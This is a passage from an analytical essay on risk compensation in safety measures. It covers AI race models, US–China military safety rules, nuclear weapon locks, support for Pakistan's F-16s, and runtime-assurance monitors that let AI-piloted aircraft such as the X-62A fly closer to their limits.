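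The outcome is different for bitter enemies who both already use a bold version with a 15% accident risk. If one gives the other a safeguard that cuts the recipient's risk to 5%, neither changes its behaviour. The total risk falls from 28% to 19%, and the donor's expected loss falls from 49 to 43. In this model, a donor therefore benefits when its rival already uses the dangerous system and loses when the safeguard leads the rival to start using it. A practical rule for donors would have to consider more than the rival's current use, but could start there.

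### How often does more safety mean more risk?

A related model by some of the same researchers treats a full reversal as unlikely. Modeling Cooperation worked with the political scientist Robert Trager to put this safety-performance tradeoff model into a web app. In the model, companies compete to build AI systems, and each level of performance has a maximum achievable level of safety. A technical breakthrough raises that maximum, and the companies can use it to build systems that are safer, more powerful, or both.

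Competition pushes companies towards performance and can use up the whole safety gain. But companies that care little about safety may already be at the performance boundary, where going further would cost too much. If so, they cannot convert a safety breakthrough into performance, and they become safer. Somewhat careful companies can still take more risk to increase performance, so a small breakthrough may not make them any safer until further ones bring them to the boundary. Helping a reckless company can therefore improve safety more than helping a fairly careful one.

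According to Modeling Cooperation, total risk can rise above its original level only if the safety gain applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. It considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The essay on the lone decision-maker is more pessimistic, but much of the disagreement is about whether the safeguard still works when people use the system as boldly as they can. If it does, both approaches allow a net increase in risk. Neither offers data on how often real safeguards hold up under such use.

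Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In the single-round example, if a lone bold state won 90% of the time instead of 75%, moderately hostile states would accept an accident risk of up to 12% instead of 8%. The article also notes that a state that overestimates its rival may overinvest in performance and make a disaster more likely.

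### What happens when computing power gets cheaper

Some assistance could improve either safety or performance, depending on how the recipient uses it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models computing power this way. Competitors buy it at a given price and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which prevents a disaster that harms them all.

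They write safety as

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where s is the odds that a competitor does not cause a disaster, Xs is the computing power it spends on safety, and p is the performance of its system. A measures how productive safety work is. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Performance in turn grows as the computing power spent on it raised to the power β.

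For identical competitors, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose θ is 1.5 and a competitor doubles its spending on both safety and performance. The extra safety spending multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.41, but the system's greater power multiplies them by 0.59. The odds therefore fall by 16% even though safety spending has doubled. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%.

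A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the recipient gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. Even helping the more safety-conscious competitor can raise the risk if it is only somewhat more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues find that bringing the competitors closer together also tends to make them take less care over safety when gains in performance greatly reduce safety.

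This differs from the Stafford model, in which catching up can calm a bitter and capable laggard. The models cover different situations, since Jensen and colleagues allow no competitor to wait or leave the race. They also describe an earlier result by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader that is far enough ahead shares some technology with a laggard in return for the laggard leaving the race. Such a deal works differently from a free safeguard, because the laggard has promised not to use the technology to compete.

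### The argument from the doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety* without assuming a race. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks an onlooker for chalk. Chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken bone into a death.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has the same form. A serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. Since people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not provide the safety measures.

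They present this as a puzzle to solve, and they do not oppose all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more powerful, and maintenance checklists for aircraft do not obviously make later crashes worse. By the same reasoning, the argument hardly applies to a device such as Auto GCAS, because its failure destroys one fighter whether it happens this year or in ten years. The argument applies much better to an AI system that controls more weapons each year.

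Whether a safeguard reduces expected damage can depend on whether the system is certain to fail eventually. Suppose a system's power, and the damage it would do by failing, grow by one unit a year. With a 20% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes after five years on average and does five units of damage. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance delays the first failure to ten years on average, when it does ten units of damage. But if operators retire the system after ten years, the safeguard cuts the chance that it ever fails from 89% to 65%, and the expected damage from a first failure falls slightly, from 3.4 units to 3.0.

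The argument also assumes that an early failure would do some good by stopping or slowing the system's expansion. If the military repaired the system and kept expanding it anyway, halving the chance of failure would halve the expected damage in every year.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies into optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than danger, so that failure may never come. Mitigators accept that failure will come but want to limit the damage. Holists consider the whole course of events, including what people learn from the first failure and the good that AI does in the meantime.

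Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimists that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety needs precise control while doing harm does not. Using AI to improve safety might let it keep pace with danger, but even a brief period in which danger got ahead could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt perfect safety, but weaker reasons to treat failure as certain within the working life of any particular system. Mitigation also seems especially practical for weapons, because limiting how many targets a system may attack reduces the damage from a failure without making the system more capable.

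### Race models from 2026

Recent models distinguish kinds of safety progress that simpler ones treat as the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises over time. If the danger from exceeding the threshold is low, racing is stable, and firms that start with equal capability cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If the danger is high, the firms can sustain a slowdown but not a race. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain either.

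Reducing the danger of going beyond the threshold can therefore turn a slowdown into a race, which is another case of risk compensation. But making the threshold rise faster favours the slowdown, plausibly because a state loses less by waiting when safety will soon catch up. So a safeguard's effect may depend on whether it makes reckless use less harmful or shortens the time a careful state must wait.

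A slowdown also requires each side to know what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot properly observe whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give in.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI laboratories. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Making every laboratory raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. The safety work is worthwhile in this scenario, but it does not change the reward for getting ahead. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which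 six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race.

Surprisingly, sharing capability findings does slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published each discovery, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the added danger from its own research. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too. A government would also find it much harder to share all its weapons research than to share a safety test.

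### Telling a competitor about a danger

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a problem similar to that of giving safety knowledge to a rival. A laboratory finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning lets them prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. The competitor may then speed up its own research, even though it fully believes the warning.

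Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. This is also relevant to the earlier dispute about restraint, because it shows that at least one developer held back a system it could have released. Ding does not claim that the announcement changed any competitor's schedule.

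In this model, a warning can speed up a rival and still reduce the chance of an accident. Suppose defenders who receive a warning cut the accident risk by 5 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds 8. If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, the average increase is 4 points, and the warning reduces risk by 1 point overall. If it speeds up after 70% of warnings, the average increase is 5.6 points, and the warning raises risk by 0.6 points overall. A laboratory that warns only to avoid the shared accident would not warn in the second case, so voluntary warnings of this kind always lower the expected risk in the model.

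Outside rewards can remove this protection. In the range where the competitor speeds up only some of the time, doubling the laboratory's total return from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers a response, so accelerated research becomes four times as frequent. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the response to each public warning.

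The same reasoning offers some reassurance about a state that gives away a safeguard purely to avoid a shared accident, provided it judges the recipient's reaction correctly, but not about one that does so for money or diplomatic credit. The comparison is also imperfect because a competitor learns from a warning that acceleration is more dangerous than it thought, whereas a safeguard makes acceleration less dangerous and so gives the recipient more reason to accelerate.

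### An experiment with people

Few experiments have tested these predictions on people in a repeated technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

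If people compensate strongly, players facing a maximum risk of 60% should have chosen the unsafe option more often than those facing 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between these groups. However, players often chose the unsafe option even at 90%, so many may have had little room to take more risks at 60%. The difference from the 10% group was larger, but after the first round it was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how the race was going.

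The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead. These findings were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned in advance to test for them. They suggest that a safeguard could make both sides bolder even if its direct effect on each is small, because one side's first bold move provokes the other.

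The setting was still far from a military one. Setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the game could not show how people treat a disaster that would also harm their opponent. The participants were individuals playing for limited stakes, with no staff, no orders and no future war to prepare for.

### What the models leave out

Most of the race models include only the shared disaster and the prize for winning. They leave out how many sorties a force flies and how many targets it hits during the race. This is a serious omission for a state that may have to fight the recipient.

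The lone commander's numbers give a rough estimate of the pressure an enemy should expect, which is aggressiveness multiplied by the chance of survival. Before the improvement, with S = 4, this pressure is 1.2. After S doubles, it is 2.8 without a ceiling and 2.1 with a ceiling of 3. The safeguard that works only in moderate use has an offset of zero, but it still raises the pressure to 1.6 because the force is equally aggressive and survives more often. The enemy is worse off in all three cases unless preventing the accidents also spares it enough harm to compensate.

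The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker that chooses a level of risk and bears the consequences. In an army, a commander may set the pace and a pilot may die as a result. The lone-commander model ends with a single disaster, so it omits the ordinary losses from which a force recovers and learns. It also omits an enemy who changes tactics, as insurgents in Iraq may have done when American vehicles became harder to destroy.

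## Have states refused safety measures because a rival would act more boldly?

China has probably come closest to refusing a safety measure because it might make a rival bolder. American warships and surveillance aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and for decades the United States has sought clearer rules for encounters between the two forces. In January 2014 Kurt Campbell, previously the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said progress had been slow because China's military saw such agreements as "giving seatbelts to speeders". According to Gertz (2014), in *Inside the Ring*, Campbell added that China wanted US forces to operate less often and less close to its borders, and did not want them to feel confident there. Six weeks earlier, a Chinese ship had crossed less than 100 yards in front of the US cruiser *Cowpens*.

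Refusing a safety measure can make sense even if bolder behaviour would cancel only part of the safety gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States flies 1,000 missions a year near China and each has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a collision, so the yearly chance of a collision is about 1%. New rules halve the danger of each mission, and the United States responds by flying 1,500. The yearly chance falls to 0.75% instead of 0.5%, so the extra missions cancel half the safety gain. Collisions are still less likely than before, but China now has 500 more missions a year off its coast. If it minds those missions more than it values the lower risk of a collision, it is better off without the rules.

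### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Campbell was an American describing Chinese views. The best evidence from China comes from interviews in International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), mostly with current or former experts at government or military think tanks. *Risky Competition* finds that Beijing is concerned that very clear commitments on avoiding collisions could make US forces less restrained, but it cites only one anonymous interview for this. Other experts complained that the existing arrangements protected US operations near China more than they protected China's forces, which seldom operate near the United States.

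In official statements, the demand is usually simpler, that foreign forces stay away. In June 2023, after a Chinese warship had cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best prevention was for foreign ships and aircraft to "not come close to our waters and airspace" (Michigan Public, 2023). Asialink's *All talk, no dialogue on Asian security* reports that Li gave much the same answer when asked about guardrails and confidence-building measures. An expert interviewed by International Crisis Group made the same point: "Don't come, and then it will be safe".

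These remarks don't show that Li expected safety rules to make American crews bolder, because China would want US forces to leave either way. The seatbelt argument may be sincere, but it is also convenient for Beijing, since it turns a dispute about where US forces may go into a reason not to discuss how to avoid collisions.

Campbell gave other reasons for China's reluctance. Its military did not want to reveal its weaknesses to a stronger one, and the Communist Party limited what officers could discuss with foreigners. China also saw uncertainty about its capabilities as a way to deter an enemy. Any of these reasons could have slowed the talks even if nobody in Beijing had thought about American boldness.

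### The American reply

The United States says its operations are legal and the danger comes from Chinese crews who approach too closely. Admiral John Aquilino, then commander of US forces in the region, described a pilot "flying off my wing at 15 feet for 45 minutes" and warned that an accident could lead to miscalculation, according to the Washington Times (2023).

A collision between the two forces is clearly a shared accident. In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. China returned the aircraft three months later. Neither government wanted a crisis, and both found it hard to back down in public.

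The American reply is right about the danger, but China may still prefer the risk of more collisions to an added American presence. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says that Chinese strategists also see crises partly as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. A government that expects to gain from a crisis will give up less to prevent it.

The comparison with seatbelts also leaves out China's part in the danger. Chinese pilots and captains create much of the risk that the rules are meant to reduce, whereas police do not cause the crashes that seatbelts protect drivers from. When Chinese pilots fly 15 feet from an American wing, they are using the risk of an accident to discourage future American flights. Safety rules would weaken this pressure even if American crews flew as before.

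### The rules China accepted

China did accept some safety measures. Since 1998 the Chinese and US militaries have had a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet in most years to discuss safety at sea. In November 2014, ten months after Campbell's remark, the two governments signed Rules of Behavior for encounters between their ships and aircraft. In September 2015 they added a section on encounters in the air. Under the rules, crews should communicate, keep a safe distance, and avoid reckless manoeuvres and simulated attacks.

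These rules are weak, however. They do not legally bind either side, and "safe distance" depends on the circumstances. Aircraft crews have to follow the international procedures only as far as practicable and compatible with their mission. American and Chinese experts agree that the rules do not cover encounters in either country's territorial sea. This excludes some of the most dangerous encounters, because US warships deliberately sail through waters that China claims as its territorial sea but the United States does not recognise as Chinese territorial sea.

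International Crisis Group describes China's approach as selective compliance. China attends the talks to show that it wants to avoid a major incident, and uses them to protest against the American presence. In December 2020 a planned meeting did not take place because the two sides could not agree on the agenda. So China appears to have accepted enough to lower the risk of a crisis without promising American crews safe passage.

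### Did US forces operate more boldly afterwards?

American activity near China did increase in some respects. The US Navy's publicly reported freedom of navigation operations in the South China Sea, in which a ship sails through waters to challenge a claim over them, rose from two or three a year in 2015 and 2016 to about nine in 2019. They then fell to about five in 2021. The rules don't explain this well, because they stayed the same throughout. China was building military bases on disputed reefs, and the first Trump administration chose to challenge its claims more often.

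Data on surveillance flights support the same conclusion. The National Institute for South China Sea Studies, a Chinese body, reported that US flights close to China rose from about 260 in 2009 to more than 1,200 in 2014. Another Chinese institute, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, counted about 1,200 in 2021 over the South China Sea alone. The two counts cover different areas, so the total may have kept growing after 2014, but flights had already more than quadrupled before the rules could have affected anyone.

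Dangerous encounters also continued. In 2016, a few months after the section on air encounters took effect, China and the United States were again arguing over the interception of an American spy plane. China demanded that the United States "immediately cease this type of close reconnaissance activity", according to the South China Morning Post. The US Pacific Fleet reported 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces between 2016 and late 2018. In one, in September 2018, a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer.

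By October 2023 the Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky interceptions of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including interceptions of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300, according to a US military news report carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. Aquilino acknowledged that not all of the 180 were unsafe. The Pentagon has also changed how it defines such incidents and how willing it is to publish them, so its figures can't be reliably compared over time. They mainly record how Chinese pilots behaved, while the seatbelt argument is about Americans. The Pentagon reported fewer of these interceptions after President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks.

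The claim that the rules would make American forces bolder is therefore a prediction, and nobody has observed it happening. The rules are also a poor test of the prediction, because crews who still meet fighters 15 feet away have gained little safety that could make them bolder.

### Hotlines, and the talks in 2026

Freeman and McFarland apply the seatbelt argument to crisis hotlines. If American leaders know they can quickly explain an accident to Beijing, they may be more willing to order operations that could cause one. Chinese leaders have often left calls unanswered. President Jiang took about a week to accept a call from President Clinton after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

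But in the autumn of 2020, when many in Beijing feared an American attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, Chinese officers took calls on the military hotline and welcomed the assurance that no attack was coming. China seems to value a hotline more when it fears what the United States may do next than when it wants the United States to worry.

Freeman and McFarland also offer explanations unrelated to boldness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker side cannot be as open as the stronger one. Chinese officers may not talk to foreigners until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Each side also has to request a call over the link at least 48 hours ahead. This would explain delays, but probably not an open refusal such as the one over the balloon.

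Military talks between the US and China have continued to depend on politics. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year. Relations were better in 2026. After President Trump visited China in May, officers from both sides met in Hawaii to discuss maritime and air safety, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026). The two sides discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and considered additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

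China and the United States held their latest maritime safety meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), which mentions no new rules. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said such talks could reduce miscalculation and friction. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss safety, but it may still object to American operations near its coast and may not answer the telephone in the next crisis.

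### The same fear in Washington

Some American analysts have applied the seatbelt argument to crisis management with China. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a state can deter an opponent by creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. A reliable way to stop a crisis from escalating removes some of this risk, and may make one side more willing to start the crisis.

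Stokes and Cooper worried that Chinese leaders might take more risks in confrontations short of war if they felt sure the United States would not escalate. They noted that China had resisted extending crisis arrangements to its coast guard and maritime militia, which often confront weaker neighbours. They did not want to end the existing arrangements, but advised Washington to seek new ones only where these would restrain China. Like the Chinese experts, they made a plausible prediction but did not show that any agreement had made the other side bolder.

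States agree on safety rules more easily when both want to carry out the dangerous activity the rules cover. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea. By then Soviet ships and aircraft were watching American forces around the world, as the Americans watched theirs, so the rules protected both sides' missions. Soviet admirals also worried that some of their young captains lacked the skill to sail so close to American ships. China has had less to gain from such rules because its forces seldom operate near the American coast. If they start operating there regularly, the rules will protect Chinese crews too, and Beijing may become more interested in them.

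### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began to fit these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe. Members of Congress who visited bases there in 1960 had seen American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry.

Locks on warheads may lead a government to handle them more boldly. A leader who fears theft or a disobedient officer can keep the warheads in a few guarded stores, perhaps in pieces, but they take longer to use and are easier for an enemy to destroy. If the warheads have reliable locks, the leader can spread them among many bases or give them to crews early in a crisis, and hold back only the code. This makes the arsenal harder to destroy and quicker to fire, but it also puts weapons within reach of more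 people.

NATO's experience fits this pattern but is weak evidence for risk compensation. The locks addressed some congressional objections to leaving weapons with allied forces, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe more than doubled during the 1960s, to about 7,000. But the United States had planned much of this expansion before it had the locks, and might have gone ahead without them.

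A rival could reasonably see this effect as good or bad. Weapons that can survive an attack make everyone safer by giving their owner less reason to fire first in a panic, but weapons that are ready to fire leave less time to discover that a warning was false. So even if locks make a government bolder, its enemy is not necessarily worse off. It is harder to say the same of a fighter that can fly lower.

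In December 1962, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the American locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. But Washington did not later supply the locks to China, whose scientists asked about them in the 1990s, or to Pakistan, although it spent about $100 million after 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases in which the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology. Ding attributes the difference mainly to how complicated the technology was and how well the two countries' scientists knew and trusted each other. McNaughton could describe the idea of a simple lock without revealing much. Later locks sat deep inside the warhead, so experts could hardly explain how to fit one without discussing how the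 warhead worked. Scientists who had cooperated for years were better able to share useful information without revealing secrets.

Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle. It forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers acquire nuclear weapons, and lawyers disagreed about whether a lock counted as such help. Safety assistance might also have looked like a reward for building a bomb. This objection did not apply in the same way to China, which is one of the five.

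The fear of bolder behaviour seems to have mattered less than any of these. It was a real concern in the debate about Pakistan, which was widely believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles. With locks on the warheads, Pakistan might have assembled and dispersed them sooner. But secrecy and the treaty were enough on their own to prevent the transfer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which treats the locks as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer, likewise warns mainly that technical help could improve the rival's capabilities.

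### American support for Pakistan's F-16s

Sweden, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, was a friendly country. Aircraft support is more contentious when it goes to one of two hostile neighbours. India, for example, objects to American support for Pakistan's roughly 75 F-16s, though it has no say in the sale.

In September 2022 the US government notified Congress of a $450 million package for Pakistan's F-16s, covering engine repairs, spare parts, technical support, and hardware and software changes. It included no new weapons, and its official purpose was to keep the aircraft able to work with American forces against terrorism. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, complained to his American counterpart. The foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told an audience in Washington that "you're not fooling anybody", saying everyone knew where Pakistan stationed its F-16s and what they were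 for. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, replied that the aircraft were not new and that the United States had a duty to maintain equipment it had sold.

The package of December 2025 was larger, at $686 million, and came seven months after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. This time the US government explicitly cited safety, saying the work would address "critical flight safety concerns" and keep the aircraft flying until 2040. But the package also included 92 sets of equipment for Link 16, a secure data network that aircraft use to share the positions of friends and enemies. Link 16 can help prevent attacks on friendly aircraft, but it also makes a group of fighters more dangerous to an opponent. The safety justification was probably genuine, since old fighters do need repairs to fly safely, but it applied to only part of the package.

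In 2022, Jaishankar objected to a more capable Pakistani fleet, not to the risk that safer aircraft would make Pakistani pilots reckless. Maintenance can make a fleet more capable without changing how pilots fly. If repairs raised the share of working F-16s from 50% to 70%, to take invented figures, India would face about 52 usable aircraft instead of 37. India would gain nothing in return, because the repairs would prevent only accidents that harm Pakistan alone.

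## How do safeguards let AI-controlled aircraft and weapons operate closer to their limits?

Repairs and spare parts let an air force fly more of its existing aircraft. A safeguard on an AI can do more, because commanders may then use a machine they would otherwise have kept on the ground, or let it fly faster and closer to other aircraft. The best-developed safeguard is runtime assurance, in which a checked monitor watches an unproven controller and overrides it when the system is about to leave a safe region. Auto GCAS is an early example, with a human pilot as the unproven controller.

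### Keeping a way out

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how such a monitor works. The AI proposes a command, such as a roll to the left, many times a second. Each time, the monitor calculates where the command would put the aircraft a moment later and simulates a backup manoeuvre from that point. The monitor allows the command if the backup would break no limits and would leave the aircraft in a state it can hold indefinitely. A drone might hover, while an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, might circle. If the simulated backup fails, the monitor blocks the command and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre at once. A safe backup should always exist, because the monitor approved the previous command only after finding one.

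The safe region is the set of conditions from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. Some conditions that break no limit now are still outside this region. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe region because no driver could stop it in time.

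The monitor works without information about how the AI makes decisions, so engineers have to check only the monitor and the backup. They don't have to repeat those checks when someone changes the AI. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, uses this approach to let strangers run their own code on its robots over the internet. Its staff could not realistically check every program, so a filter keeps the robots from colliding whatever the code commands.

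Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety. Its safety guarantee depends on the monitor's mathematical model of the aircraft and no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model.

### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

The simpler kind of monitor either passes the AI's command unchanged or replaces it completely with the backup's, as in Auto GCAS. Engineers can check a single fixed backup manoeuvre thoroughly, but the takeover is abrupt. If the AI keeps pushing towards the limit, control may switch back and forth between the AI and the backup.

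The other kind, a correcting monitor, looks for the safe command closest to the one the AI gave. If an AI commands full throttle near a wall, a switching monitor might brake to a halt, while a correcting monitor would reduce the throttle just enough for the drone to stop in time. Correcting usually takes more computing but interrupts the task less. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tried this approach in a simulation of an F-16 flown by a neural network, and concluded that it allows higher performance than using a cautious backup directly.

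Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ, the backup's share of the command, is set to e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β determines how late the backup takes effect. It is close to zero far from a limit and reaches one at the limit. For example, if h is in seconds and β is 0.5 (an invented value), the backup supplies under 1% of the command with ten seconds left, 37% with two seconds and 78% with half a second.

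Singletary and colleagues tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. A human pilot, standing in for an unreliable AI, tried to break the limits, which were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft never crossed the boundary or the height limits, though it exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g. It could also fly along a limit for long periods. They say they designed the system to allow this because a cautious system that cuts in early may prevent an aircraft from doing its job. Bolder flying is therefore an intended result, as it is with carefree handling.

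### A drone and a wall

Suppose a drone can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At a speed v, it needs this distance to stop:

0.2v + v² / (2 × 5)

When an obstacle is 50 metres away, the aircraft can stop in time from a speed of up to about 21 m/s. Operators who do not trust the AI to brake in time might limit it to 10 m/s everywhere. A monitor that continually calculates the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop in time lets them drop that limit, which roughly doubles the usable speed at 50 metres.

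| Distance to the obstacle | Highest speed from which the drone can stop |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 6 m/s |
| 12 m | 10 m/s |
| 25 m | 15 m/s |
| 50 m | 21 m/s |
| 100 m | 31 m/s |

The monitor replaces a fixed speed limit with one based on the drone's distance from an obstacle. A fixed limit of 10 m/s is right only at 12 metres, because it is unsafe at shorter distances and unnecessarily slow at longer ones. The monitor makes the drone slower near obstacles and faster everywhere else, so it can improve safety and performance together without better brakes.

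Flying at the exact limit leaves no room for error. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a drone that starts to stop from 21 m/s at 50 metres will hit the obstacle at almost 10 m/s. Designing the monitor for the weaker braking would lower the permitted speed only to 19 m/s, so a reasonable buffer slows the drone only slightly in this example. But somebody has to choose the buffer's size, and in war there is pressure to make it smaller. Auto GCAS already gives pilots this choice, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Its normal setting has adequate buffers for most flying, while its minimum setting shrinks them for low-level flight and protects the pilot less.

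### AI pilots in close combat

The Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with the Air Force, first put AI agents in control of the X-62A aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023, the agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

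The agents learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, where no rule stopped them from overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added that rule before the real dogfights. The Washington Times (2024) notes that an agent that won all five of its simulated fights against a human had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Fear keeps human pilots away from some limits, but an agent trained only to win has no such habit, and it has little incentive to develop one if a monitor will stop it at the limit anyway.

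The team trained and tested the agents on avoiding collisions, staying within the aircraft's limits, following combat training rules and firing only where the path was clear. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", so nobody had proved mathematically that the agents would meet these requirements. The crews also had criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the companies involved. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI through an independent system.

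The safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. DVIDS (2024) reports that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat during part of a simulated dogfight in May 2024, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

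This record is encouraging but short. Even if the chance of needing a takeover were the same on every flight, 21 flights without one would be consistent with a true rate as high as 13%. Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so no single version built up much of a safety record.

### Did the safeguards make the tests possible?

Safeguards probably let AI-controlled aircraft operate closer to their limits, at least in tests with people aboard and another crewed jet nearby. Kohler writes that the high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such systems. The X-62A supplied that control. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the design of the aircraft's safety trip system, which disconnects experimental software, "key to accelerating autonomy test". The team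 can fly an AI agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Engineers sometimes loaded agents from a laptop beside the aircraft or after take-off.

The official worked on the project and so had reason to praise it, and the Air Force could have learned some of the same lessons with uncrewed aircraft. The explanation is still plausible, because the trip system, like any runtime monitor, does not need a new safety case each time the AI changes. Without it, engineers would have had to check thousands of new lines of code before every flight or fly far less often.

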